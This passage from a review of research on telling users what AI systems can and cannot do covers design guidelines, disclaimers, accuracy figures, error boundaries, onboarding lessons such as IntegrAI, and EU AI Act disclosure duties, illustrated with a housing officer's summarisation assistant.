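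This process is good evidence that practitioners can recognise the guidelines in real products, though the team recruited them through mailing lists at one software company. It is weaker evidence that following the guidelines helps users. Amershi and colleagues chose rules that an evaluator can check by looking at an interface, but looking at a statement about capabilities doesn't show whether users understand it. Tests with users came later, including experiments with 1,043 participants described in *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021).

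Google and Apple published guidelines in 2019. In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020), Wright, Wang and colleagues counted 113 from Google and 59 from Apple. They found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines. Nearly 40% of Microsoft's guidelines concerned users' expectations and mental models, while Google paid more attention to training data and the AI model. Wright and colleagues considered many of the guidelines aspirational and wanted research on whether the companies followed them.

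*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) still presents Microsoft's list as a standard reference, although the original team tested it on products with fairly narrow functions. Designers can't list every use of a general-purpose assistant the way they can for an activity tracker. Teams also turn to guidelines like these rather late in a project, after they have settled on a product. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023), practitioners who had used Google's guidebook said they wanted more help with the early work of generating ideas and choosing a problem to solve.

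### Five ways to show a capability

Microsoft has since added design patterns, which are reusable solutions for applying each guideline. Microsoft's *Make clear what the system can do* introduces five for Guideline 1 and gives the example of a fitness tracker that counts steps for walking and running. Its owner might wrongly expect it to track cycling, which is the same task in a different domain, or sleep quality, which is a different task.

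The simplest pattern is an introductory blurb. According to Microsoft's *Pattern 1A*, it should be no longer than a sentence, take under ten seconds to read and be easy to dismiss. The officer's assistant could open with "Summarises the reports you select and links each point to its source." Microsoft warns against catchy blurbs that don't describe the product, and against words such as "magic" that make it seem mysterious. But one practitioner in the 2019 study credited an email product with following Guideline 2 because its help text used the word "magic", which suggested to them that the makers couldn't quite explain what it did.

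Designers can also show capabilities through controls. With a "link to sources" checkbox next to the Summarise button, the officer would learn about the feature when she could use it. Microsoft's *Expose system controls* recommends putting such controls where users often look, but notes that they may disorient people who don't like to learn by exploring. For people who already know the type of system, Microsoft's *Pattern 1B* suggests explaining how the system's outputs depend on its inputs.

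The remaining patterns use examples. One demonstrates possible inputs, such as a sample request in the text box. The other shows possible outputs, which Microsoft's *Pattern 1E* (2021) recommends when a full introduction would be too complex. Designers can choose outputs that are popular, suit the user's current task, or are varied enough to show the system's range. Microsoft adds that examples may also help users see how well the system works, but this depends on which ones the designer picks. The officer would learn nothing about how well the system summarizes handwritten reports from excellent summaries of typed ones.

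All five patterns are better suited to showing what a system can do than what it can't. The officer could read the blurb, tick the checkbox and see the sample summary, and still assume that her own summary will update itself. To prevent this, a designer has to add "Runs only when you ask", which takes up part of the ten seconds.

### Asking users what they would do with the information

Users can help designers choose which limits to mention. AIhub's *Bridging the gap between user expectations and AI capabilities* (2024) describes the AI-DEC, a set of cards for designing explanations together with the people who will receive them. The cards cover an explanation's content, its medium, how often and for how long it appears, and the direction it travels within an organisation. Its developers tried the method with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. Participants in management wanted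 detailed explanations when a system was new, to overcome resistance to it, and shorter ones once people were using it.

These sessions produced designs suited to different jobs, but they did not measure whether the resulting explanations helped anyone understand a system more accurately. The officer would also be unlikely to pick a card about folder access if she assumed the assistant was watching the folder.

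Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked what people would do with each piece of information. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI system's recommendation, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. Each looked at a mock-up screen and described what they would want to know and what they would do next. From the interviews, Mansi and colleagues compiled 12 categories of information and 60 actions.

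Accuracy figures were of limited use. One teacher said that knowing a system was accurate would motivate them to use it. Another did not know what counted as a good figure and wondered what would happen to the 5% of students whom a 95% accurate system got wrong. Printing "95% accurate" would have followed Guideline 2, but it would not have told this teacher what to do about a mistake.

Participants most often wanted references to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards, to compare with the system's output. Linked quotations would let the officer make a similar check. Participants also wanted to know how to get help and how soon it would come. One doctor thought 20 minutes was about right for a medical question, while a teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy any faith in the system.

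Participants did not distinguish the model from its explanations or the rest of the interface, and called all of it "the system". A complaint that "the system doesn't fit how I work" might therefore be about a missing button, and a team that takes it as a comment on the model could spend months fixing the wrong thing. For the same reason, a statement about "the model" may mean little to the officer unless it tells her what will happen when she presses Summarise.

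Mansi and colleagues used a non-interactive mock-up and interviewed people about imagined decisions, so they recorded what people expected to do, which may differ from what they would do on a busy ward. Their question is still a good way to choose which limits to disclose. For example, the officer can act on "Check any figures from handwritten notes" but not on "May be inaccurate".

### What the law requires

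The European Union's AI Act covers two of the handovers along this route. For the one from model developer to product company, Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give companies that build on them documentation that enables a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. This duty has applied since August 2025, but free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the technical means needed to integrate it, and information about its training data. The list does not include error rates, so a company may still have to find out for itself how often the model misreads a table, for example.

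Article 13 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must give instructions for use to the *deployer*, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and measures for human oversight. They describe the finished system, so they could answer questions that a model card leaves open. But somebody at the deployer still has to pass the relevant parts on to the person using the system.

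These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026, as The National Law Review reported that July. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The listed areas include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. A tool that only summarises inspection reports might well fall outside these areas.

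### When the seller overclaims

In the United States, regulators can use general consumer law against false claims about what an AI product can do. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission announced an action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission's complaint, the underlying model was built to classify academic writing and was 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The settlement barred Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

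If the complaint is right, the tool worked on only one kind of text, and customers bought it for other kinds without being told of this limit. The summarisation model in the Transparency Note had a similar weakness with conversations, but Microsoft documented it.

Sellers have an incentive to overclaim because a bold claim helps sell the product immediately, while its errors show up later and may affect someone else, such as a landlord who receives a notice based on a wrong figure. They also have a reason not to overclaim. Microsoft warns in its patterns that inflated expectations frustrate users and can make them abandon a product. However, the works it cites for this date from 2008 to 2018, and the risk of losing users restrains sellers less if users don't notice the errors.

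The Workado case is evidence that exaggerated claims reach the market, although no court ruled on the allegations. It doesn't show how common such claims are, because regulators choose which companies to pursue. The interviews by Liao and colleagues provide some evidence of the pressure inside companies. One participant said that designers "have to advocate for users, not just business outcomes", and participants often objected to using the summarisation model at all after reading a list of its potential harms. Designers who join a project late have less chance to object, and they may not control the sales page. If the council bought its assistant because the seller promised summaries that are "always up to date", the officer's mistake about the folder began with that promise, and a line of text beside the Summarise button would have to correct it.

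## Telling users about capabilities and limits before they start

Before the housing officer starts work, the supplier of her assistant can correct her misunderstandings of it in several ways, but each suits a different mistake. If she doesn't know about linked quotations, the supplier needs to mention them, and a warning about errors won't help. If she trusts the assistant's figures too much, a longer list of features could make that problem worse.

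| Form of disclosure | What she might see | Belief it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory text | "Summarises inspection reports of up to 50 pages" | What the assistant is for |
| Sample prompts | "Summarise these reports and quote the sentence behind each point" | What she could ask for, and how to word it |
| Feature icons or a specification sheet | "Linked quotations: on. Web search: off. Scheduled runs: not available." | Which tools and access this product has |
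| Accuracy figure | "Reads 8 in 10 handwritten figures correctly" | How often it goes wrong |
| Adjustable error setting | A slider from "flag only clear hazards" to "flag anything that might be a hazard" | Which kind of mistake to expect |
| Standing notice | "AI can make mistakes" | Whether she needs to check at all |

Introductory texts are good at showing what a system covers. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations*, a page of design guidance, includes an example text for an app called Plant Pal. In it, the app offers to determine whether more than 400 types of plant native to the United States are safe for adults, cats and dogs. Someone with a tropical houseplant can see that the app may not cover it. But someone whose cat has just eaten a leaf also needs to know how often the app mistakes a poisonous plant for a safe one, and the text doesn't mention errors.

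Sample prompts can help with wording as well as ideas. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Task Supportive and Personalized Human-Large Language Model Interaction*, found that supportive functions in a ChatGPT-like interface helped people manage their expectations and refine their prompts. The finding covers the functions together, so it doesn't show the effect of sample prompts alone.

A specification sheet is better suited to limits of access because it can list things that are switched off, but it has to be complete. People in the experiment by Mao and colleagues took a list of functions fairly literally, so the officer may assume that the product lacks anything the sheet leaves out.

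People disagree about what numbers such as accuracy figures mean. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users in March 2025 about percentages showing a chatbot's confidence in an answer. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during their interview. An accuracy figure describes the whole system rather than one answer, but it seems just as easy to misread.

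Changing a product's appearance is a poor substitute for any of these. In the 2024 survey, a mock terminal and lined paper meant to correct people's expectations made hardly any difference.

### Preparing people for a tool that is wrong half the time

Google PAIR argues that admitting a prediction could be wrong may reduce people's trust in that prediction but lead them to use the product more in the long run, because they are less likely to over-trust it and be disappointed. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested a similar idea on a Scheduling Assistant they had designed to fall short of users' expectations. It worked inside a copy of the Outlook inbox, highlighting sentences that looked like meeting requests, and users could click a highlight for a shortcut to add the meeting to their calendar. In pretests people expected it to be right about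 75% of the time, so the team set its accuracy at 50%.

The researchers designed three ways to prepare users. An accuracy indicator showed a half-filled gauge marked 50%. An explanation showed four example sentences and whether the assistant counted each as a request. One result appeared to be a mistake, because the assistant did not count "Can we discuss in the morning?" A slider let users choose between fewer detections, with some missed requests, and more detections, with more false alarms.

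An initial study recruited 150 US adults, of whom 116 passed an attention check. They tried the assistant on four emails and saw one or more of the three designs. Those who saw the gauge expected the assistant to work about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for those who didn't. The gauge brought expectations closer to the truth, but they were still above the 50% it showed. Perhaps people gave more weight to their own brief trial.

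The explanation raised people's rating of their own understanding from 5.44 to 5.90 out of 7, but nobody tested whether they could predict the assistant's mistakes. The slider raised their feeling of control from 4.67 to 5.62.

Of another 400 people recruited for the main experiment, 325 remained after attention checks. Each handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right half the time, but the eager version's errors were mostly false highlights, while the cautious version's were mostly missed requests. The table also gives *precision*, the share of highlights that were correct, and *recall*, the share of real requests that the assistant highlighted.

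| | Eager version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False highlights | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 38.5% | 71.4% |
| Recall | 71.4% | 38.5% |
| Average accuracy as users perceived it | 71% | 58% |
| Average acceptance, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Acceptance combined five ratings, including whether people would use the assistant, recommend it or find it annoying. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer the cautious version, in line with practitioners' common belief that false alarms are worse for users. They suggest the opposite happened because users can recover more easily from a false alarm than from a missed request. A user can ignore a false highlight at a glance, but after a missed request she has to read the email carefully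 and enter the meeting by hand.

The counts also imply that people using the cautious version had 13 real meeting requests in their inbox, while the other group had 7, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap.

Preparation helped only with the cautious version. With that version, average acceptance was 4.56 among the 23 people who had no preparation and 5.23 among the 58 who saw one of the three designs. With the eager version, preparation made no significant difference, presumably because people who had expected 75% accuracy were hardly disappointed when the tool felt 71% accurate. The team had to drop the groups that saw combinations of designs, because their acceptance had differed from the other groups' before the task began.

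When the team compared the three designs separately, only the slider had a clearly significant effect, in a group of just 18 people. But the assistant's behaviour in the task depended on the version each participant had been assigned, so moving the slider apparently changed nothing. If so, the most successful design worked by giving people a control that had no effect, and a real product that did this would be deceiving its users.

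Preparation did not make people better at the task. Their average accuracy score was 0.91 without it and 0.88 with it, and the time they took did not differ significantly either. Participants accepted the tool more readily after looking at the designs for only about 15 seconds. It is less clear whether this was good for them, since they became more willing to use a tool that was wrong half the time without getting better at catching its errors.

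### What people prefer to read

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) tested Microsoft's 18 guidelines with 1,043 participants, using one experiment per guideline. A *factorial survey* presents short descriptions of a situation and varies particular details. Each participant read about two fictional office products, identical except that one followed a guideline and the other broke it. Without using either product, participants rated both and then chose between them. Some read that the products worked well most of the time, while others read that they worked well only sometimes.

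Li and colleagues tested "Make clear what the system can do" with a product that coached people practising a presentation. One version promised feedback on speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate words. The other read "We will help you improve your presentation style." Of 64 participants, 55 preferred the specific version. Participants' ratings of the two versions differed much less. The effects on feeling secure, feeling less uncertain and perceived performance were small, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

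Twelve people said the coach with the specific description would give more detailed feedback, although both descriptions were meant to refer to the same feature. They may have read a clearer description as a sign of a better product. The survey couldn't show whether that description helped them understand the coach more accurately. To test that, Li and colleagues would have needed to ask a question such as whether the coach would comment on posture or slides, which neither description mentioned.

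In the experiment on "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", one product introduced slide designs with "Here are designs you might like" and the other with "Here are designs you will like". Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 couldn't tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but didn't connect it with how well the product might perform. Li and colleagues discarded the results. But practitioners in the earlier study had counted "we think you'll like" as a clear application of the same guideline. Designers may think such wording communicates uncertainty when most of their users don't read it that way.

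Confident wording can also attract people. In another of these experiments, a writing tool used either polite wording ("Consider using...") or blunt wording ("You made a mistake."). Most participants preferred the polite version. One who chose the blunt version said that its confidence "makes me trust it more than I trust myself", though the tone was no evidence that the tool's corrections were right.

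Averages can hide differences between users. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the answers of 1,016 of the participants by five aspects of cognitive style: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, motivation for using technology, way of gathering information and way of learning new software. They found 112 patterns of difference between groups, in 15 of the 16 usable experiments. Thirty-three concerned attitude to risk, and in 30 of those the more risk-averse people gave lower ratings.

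In the experiment on explaining a system's behaviour, the better product offered an explanation button, but participants never saw an explanation. Most risk-tolerant people felt in control anyway, while many risk-averse people did not. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these risk-averse people may have needed to see what the explanation would contain. A link labelled "Known limitations" could likewise reassure people who never open it and leave cautious people unsatisfied.

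For the guideline on showing capabilities, people's product ratings differed by their confidence with computers and how they gather information, but not by their attitude to risk. The overall count of 112 differences is probably too high, because it includes some that were significant only before correction for multiple tests. In the experiment on showing relevant information, for example, 16 differences by attitude to risk were significant before correction and 10 afterwards. Because these are differences in product ratings, they don't show who understood a disclosure.

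### Does a warning change anything?

A general chat assistant has no single accuracy figure to display, so its maker usually shows a general warning instead. In 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all displayed a short warning near the text box that the assistant could make mistakes and users should check its answers. The warning was the same whether a user asked for a birthday poem or a drug dose, and it included nothing about which tools were available.

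Most users already knew from experience that AI systems make mistakes. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month, and 81% reported receiving false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. To help such people, a warning has to do more than state that mistakes happen. It might make them more skeptical of a doubtful answer, prompt them to check it, or improve their final decision.

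Evidence on how disclaimers affect belief is mixed. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI. Some had no disclaimer, and others had one in small or bold type at the end or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The averages ranged only from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement had no significant effect. But the 3.12 came from paragraphs without any disclaimer, so it's hard to know what people were rating. Some respondents took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence. A few comments don't establish the subtitle's claim that disclaimers create overconfidence, but it is a real possibility that designers could test.

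Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each saw one mock conversation in which a chatbot answered a gardening, mathematics or medical question, either correctly or incorrectly. Some people also saw an indicator, such as a "low confidence" label, a figure of 85% or 30%, or icons for sources. The indicators slightly changed people's perceptions of the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. A label may therefore matter most when users have no better evidence of whether an answer is correct, as is often the case in ordinary use, where nobody reveals the right answer.

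A warning can make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. In an experiment with 419 people, a warning made them better at detecting invented content without significantly changing how truthful they found genuine answers.

Users who believe an AI system's answers less don't necessarily check them. Warren and colleagues measured perceptions in their experiment and self-reported habits in their survey. About 95% of respondents said they checked answers sometimes but not always, and only 14 people in 1,000 said they always did. Liao and Sundar's health experiment is a little more informative because its verification button, unlike its warning icon, built checking into the screen.

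Tests of people's final decisions are less encouraging. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a randomised experiment in which some participants saw a fixed disclaimer, like the ones on real chatbots, attached to every piece of advice. The researchers produced the disclaimer by prompting the model to disclose its own limitations. Other participants saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, or advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to a later review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the 400 participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated numbers from images. All three methods reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment.

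But they generally failed to improve *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model. A user who rejects more advice overall will accept fewer wrong answers but will also reject some right ones.

### Writing a notice that helps

An invented example shows how much the wording can matter. An assistant summarises 100 inspection reports and gets a figure wrong in 20 of the summaries. Fifteen of the errors are in summaries of the 30 handwritten reports, and the other 5 are in summaries of the 70 typed ones. The housing officer has time to check 30 reports and always finds any error in the ones she checks.

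With the notice "AI can make mistakes", she has no reason to check one report before another. If she picks 30 at random, she can expect to find

30/100 × 20 = 6 errors.

The specific notice, "Check any figures from handwritten notes", leads her to check the 30 handwritten reports, where she finds 15 errors, nine more than she finds with the same amount of work under the general notice. If she has no time to check anything, the general notice can only make her trust all 100 summaries a little less, while the specific one leaves her with good reason to use the summaries of typed reports.

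Specific wording also partly addresses the complaint that people know an assistant's limits and ignore them. People seem to understand that checking everything would waste time, and someone who doesn't verify a recipe may be making a sensible choice. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing, entertainment or games. About 39% said an important or high-stakes subject motivated them to check.

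People in a hurry may still skip an important check. One interviewee said she probably wouldn't look at a source if she was in a rush, because of the extra work. Interviewees preferred excerpts from the source to bare links for the same reason. A warning about handwritten figures would be more useful with an image of the handwriting next to each number, so the officer could compare them in a second or two.

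Repetition is a more serious problem for a standing notice. The officer sees the same line every day, above good summaries and bad ones, and may well stop reading it. Short experiments can't show how fast this happens. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* acknowledges that the effect of a fixed disclaimer may not last in long-term use. The difference Todkar takes as a sign of "banner blindness" is too small to need explaining. On paragraphs about AI, the influence people reported averaged 3.11 with a top banner, the lowest result, and 3.12 with no disclaimer. A better test would follow people through several weeks of ordinary work and record what they checked.

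Designers can avoid some of the repetition by showing a notice only when it applies. The line about handwriting, for example, should appear only if the officer selects a handwritten report. Modest evidence supports putting reminders close to the answer. In an experiment with 199 computer science undergraduates, researchers built reminders such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy" into an AI tutor's replies, and these seemed to reduce students' over-reliance on wrong advice. A summary of the tutor's goals, which students saw before they started, conveyed its purpose well but may have raised their expectations too high.

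Users need to know about some limits before a mistake reveals them. The officer will get no warning when her summary stops matching the folder, so the supplier has to tell her that it doesn't update. A line on the summary itself, such as "Made on 3 March. Does not update.", would be hard to misunderstand, and she would see it again when she quoted from the summary a month later.

Designers can't list everything an assistant lacks, but they can start with the capabilities people wrongly assume it has. In the WildChat logs, a "Cannot open links" notice would have been relevant to about half of the conversations in which users asked for a missing capability. The best time to show it would have been when someone pasted a link. None of the trials described here tested such a notice, but some WildChat users pasted in the text themselves after a clear refusal, which gives the idea some indirect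 support.

This approach depends on being able to put the limit into words. "Handwritten figures" and "links" are categories the officer can recognise before she starts. It would have been much harder to write a line separating the football puzzles Llama-2 could solve from the ones it couldn't.

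## Teaching users where a system succeeds and where it fails

A user who knows only a system's average accuracy can't tell which of its answers to accept. Suppose the housing officer's assistant sorts reported defects into urgent and non-urgent. Seventy per cent of the cases are easy, and it gets 95% of those right. The other 30% are hard, and it gets 45% of those right. Its overall accuracy is

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 45% = 66.5% + 13.5% = 80%.

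The officer gets 75% of both kinds right on her own. If she knows only the average, her best policy is to accept every answer, which makes her right 80% of the time. If she can tell easy cases from hard ones, she can accept the assistant's answers on the easy cases and decide the hard ones herself:

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 75% = 66.5% + 22.5% = 89%.

She gains nine points from the same assistant. But she might give it the wrong cases. People tend to want help with whatever they find difficult, so she might decide the easy cases herself and hand over the hard ones. She would then be right only 66% of the time, which is worse than working alone.

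The gain depends on the officer recognising a hard case before she knows the answer, and on her being better at hard cases than the assistant. If she also got only 45% of them right, knowing which were hard would leave her overall accuracy at 80%, unless she could pass them to a colleague.

### What makes an error boundary easy to learn

The line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong is its *error boundary*. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns whether the output is correct. A user's mental model includes her own guess at this function. She may have to express that guess in different terms from the system's, because she and the system may have different information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips his tablets, while the software has only his medical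 records.

Bansal and colleagues expected a boundary to be easier to learn if it is *parsimonious*, meaning that a short rule describes it. For example, "wrong for older patients with high blood pressure" is shorter than a rule that adds "and for younger patients with low blood pressure". They expected a boundary to be harder to learn if it is *stochastic*, meaning that the system is sometimes right where the rule predicts a mistake, or wrong where it predicts a correct answer. They also expected people to struggle when each case has more features, because there are more possible rules to consider.

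They tested this with a game about an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective, and the player either accepted the recommendation or pressed a button to compute the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing, so accepting paid off on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't rely on expertise and could score well only by learning when Marvin failed. Each version of the game had 25 players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks.

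On average, players got closer to the best possible score as they played, but learning could be slow. Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. This rule involved just two features and had no exceptions, yet one player took about 45 rounds to settle on it. The player learned to reject Marvin's answers about small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to reject Marvin's answers about those too, and then accepted an answer about a small red circle again.

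Scores were lower when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and they generally fell as objects had more visible features. In some versions, Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never wrong on the others, and more players made the right choice as the game went on. When he was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of correct choices stayed near 50%.

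The payoffs may partly explain that last result. Accepting Marvin's answer on the objects outside the rule earned an average of only

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent,

so players had little reason to find out that it was worth doing. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove spam. This probably excluded some honest people who never worked out the rule, so learning may be harder than the results suggest.

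They recommend that developers consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are more predictable. In the officer's case, an assistant that is right on 93% of easy cases and 43% of hard ones averages 78%. If she can recognise the hard cases, she and the assistant together reach 87.6%, compared with 80% for a more accurate assistant whose mistakes she can't anticipate.

### Describing failures when they matter

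Users who learn a system's limits by trial and error make a mistake each time they learn one. Developers may already know some of these limits from testing, and Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried telling users about them through *behaviour descriptions*, which are details of how a system performs on a particular group of cases. They recommend keeping the descriptions short, limiting them to common or serious problems, and giving users something they can act on.

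The study recruited 225 people for three tasks, with 25 people in each version of each task. Participants classified 30 items without AI, with an AI system's answers, or with its answers and descriptions of its behaviour. The descriptions, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", appeared beside the ten items on which the system was unreliable. Participants who saw them therefore didn't have to remember where the system was unreliable or recognise those items unaided.

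| Task | Items that came with a description | Gain in accuracy over people without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a hotel review is genuine | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) |
| Label a satellite image | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Identify a bird | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points (0 to 16) |

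These gains combine the effect of the AI system with the effect of the descriptions. A comparison with people who saw only the system's answers is more useful, and it showed no significant overall difference in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The descriptions helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People who saw only the system's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the descriptions avoided this. With satellite images, participants were already about 90% accurate on their own and could spot the system's errors without being warned.

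With hotel reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the reviews they covered. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the system was probably wrong but didn't know what to do about it. People without AI got only about 56% of the reviews right, so their own judgement was a poor substitute. But a review is either genuine or fake, so participants could have chosen the opposite of the system's answer. On reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the opposite answer would have been right four times out of five. A description that included this advice might have worked much better.

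The study suggests that descriptions also made people more willing to accept the system's answers on ordinary items, where it was right 95% of the time. The evidence for this is weak, because the significant differences on those items were between people with AI and people without it.

The system's answers were also mock-ups with a fixed error rate. Participants were told that it was 90% accurate, but its accuracy on the 30 items was 73%. Descriptions might matter less if the stated figure were correct. Descriptions did not significantly change participants' ratings of how helpful and trustworthy the system was, so a product team that collected only ratings would probably have missed even the woodpecker effect.

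### Finding weak spots and turning them into lessons

Cabrera and colleagues chose their groups from failures that earlier research had identified, but a company with a new system may not have a list of known failures. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) present IntegrAI, a five-step method that finds a system's weak spots automatically and teaches them to users before they start work.

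1. People do the task both alone and with the AI system, with no lessons on when to rely on it. The researchers record the right answer, the system's answer, the person's unaided answer and whether people used the system's answer.
2. Software turns each example into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar examples have similar lists.
3. An algorithm searches for a region of similar examples where people would do better if they changed their habits, either by relying on the system more or by ignoring it. It adds regions one at a time, and each has to be a reasonable size and call for the same action on most of its examples.
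4. A language model describes the region in words after seeing 15 examples from inside it and 5 from outside. The software then finds an outside example that fits the description closely and an inside example that fits it poorly, and the language model revises the description to take account of them.
5. The user works through a lesson on each region. She tries an example, sees whether she and the system were right, and then reads the description and the recommended action. She can also see how accurate people and the system are in that region and browse more examples. Lessons with examples she got wrong come round again.

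The search in step 3 maximises

gain from a region = the sum, over its examples, of (error under the person's current habit − error under the recommended action),

where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. As an invented example, take a region of 100 foggy road photos. People ignore the system there and make 30 mistakes, but would make only 10 if they accepted its answers. The gain is 20. If people already accepted the system's answers there, the gain would be zero, so the method doesn't spend a lesson on something they already do.

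The revision in step 4 matters because the first description is often too broad. For a set of photos of empty highways at night, the language model first described highways at night in any weather and didn't mention the lack of traffic. After the software gave it counterexamples, including a busy city street, its description specified a clear and uncongested highway.

Mozannar's team tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and professional subjects, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo's answers and one-sentence explanations. Some participants received case-by-case recommendations to use or ignore the system, either with the lessons or instead of them.

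| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

IntegrAI's lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, to 82.6%, which was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). People also used the system's answer on 25.5% of photos, compared with 16.5% without lessons. A simpler form of training, with regions from another method and no descriptions, reached 80.4% accuracy. That was not significantly better than no lessons, but it was too close to the result for IntegrAI's lessons to show that they were better.

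On MMLU, the lessons had no effect. When people received recommendations without lessons, their accuracy was about five points lower, though not significantly so after correction (p = 0.101), and they took about six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo was 20 points more accurate than the participants, and that its explanations sometimes already showed that it was unsure. The accuracy gap resembles the case of the officer who is no better than her assistant at hard cases, and who may correctly reject an answer and then replace it with another wrong one.

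Every participant, including those without lessons, read a card about the AI system. For traffic lights, the card gave the average accuracy and the accuracy for several kinds of photo, such as 90% for photos with more than five traffic lights and 62% for photos with one to four. The results therefore measure what the lessons added to a card that was already fairly informative.

### Questioning a system automatically

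Recording people's work and preparing lessons takes a lot of effort and produces rules about when to accept an answer. A user of a robot or a planning system may instead need to know what it can do and under what conditions. *User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* (Verma and Srivastava, 2024) describes a module that determines this by querying the system, without access to its internal design.

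The module needs the system itself, a simulator in which the system can try out instructions, and a list of concepts the user understands. For a delivery robot, these might include "the door is open" and "the robot is holding the parcel". The module produces a description of each capability in those terms, including what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. For example, the robot can deliver a parcel if it is holding the parcel and the door is open, and afterwards the parcel will be in the room.

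Even a short list of concepts allows many possible descriptions. For each of ten facts, a capability might require it to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sets of conditions. The module avoids testing them one by one by comparing two partial descriptions that differ, for example on whether the door has to be open. It plans a sequence of instructions for which the two descriptions predict different results, has the system run the sequence in the simulator, and compares the outcome with the predictions. It then rejects the description that was wrong, along with every more detailed description built on it. It repeats this process, using the earlier results to choose each new test.

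The first version, from 2021, worked for systems whose surroundings were fully visible and whose actions always had the same result. Later versions could identify high-level capabilities for themselves, handle actions with uncertain results, or revise an old description after the system changed. In a user study, two groups of 54 people answered five questions about how a game-playing agent could get from one situation to another. The group given descriptions of the agent's capabilities answered faster and more accurately than the group given descriptions of its basic actions. This suggests the capability descriptions had a useful level of detail, but the study did not test whether people would recognise a task the agent couldn't do safely.

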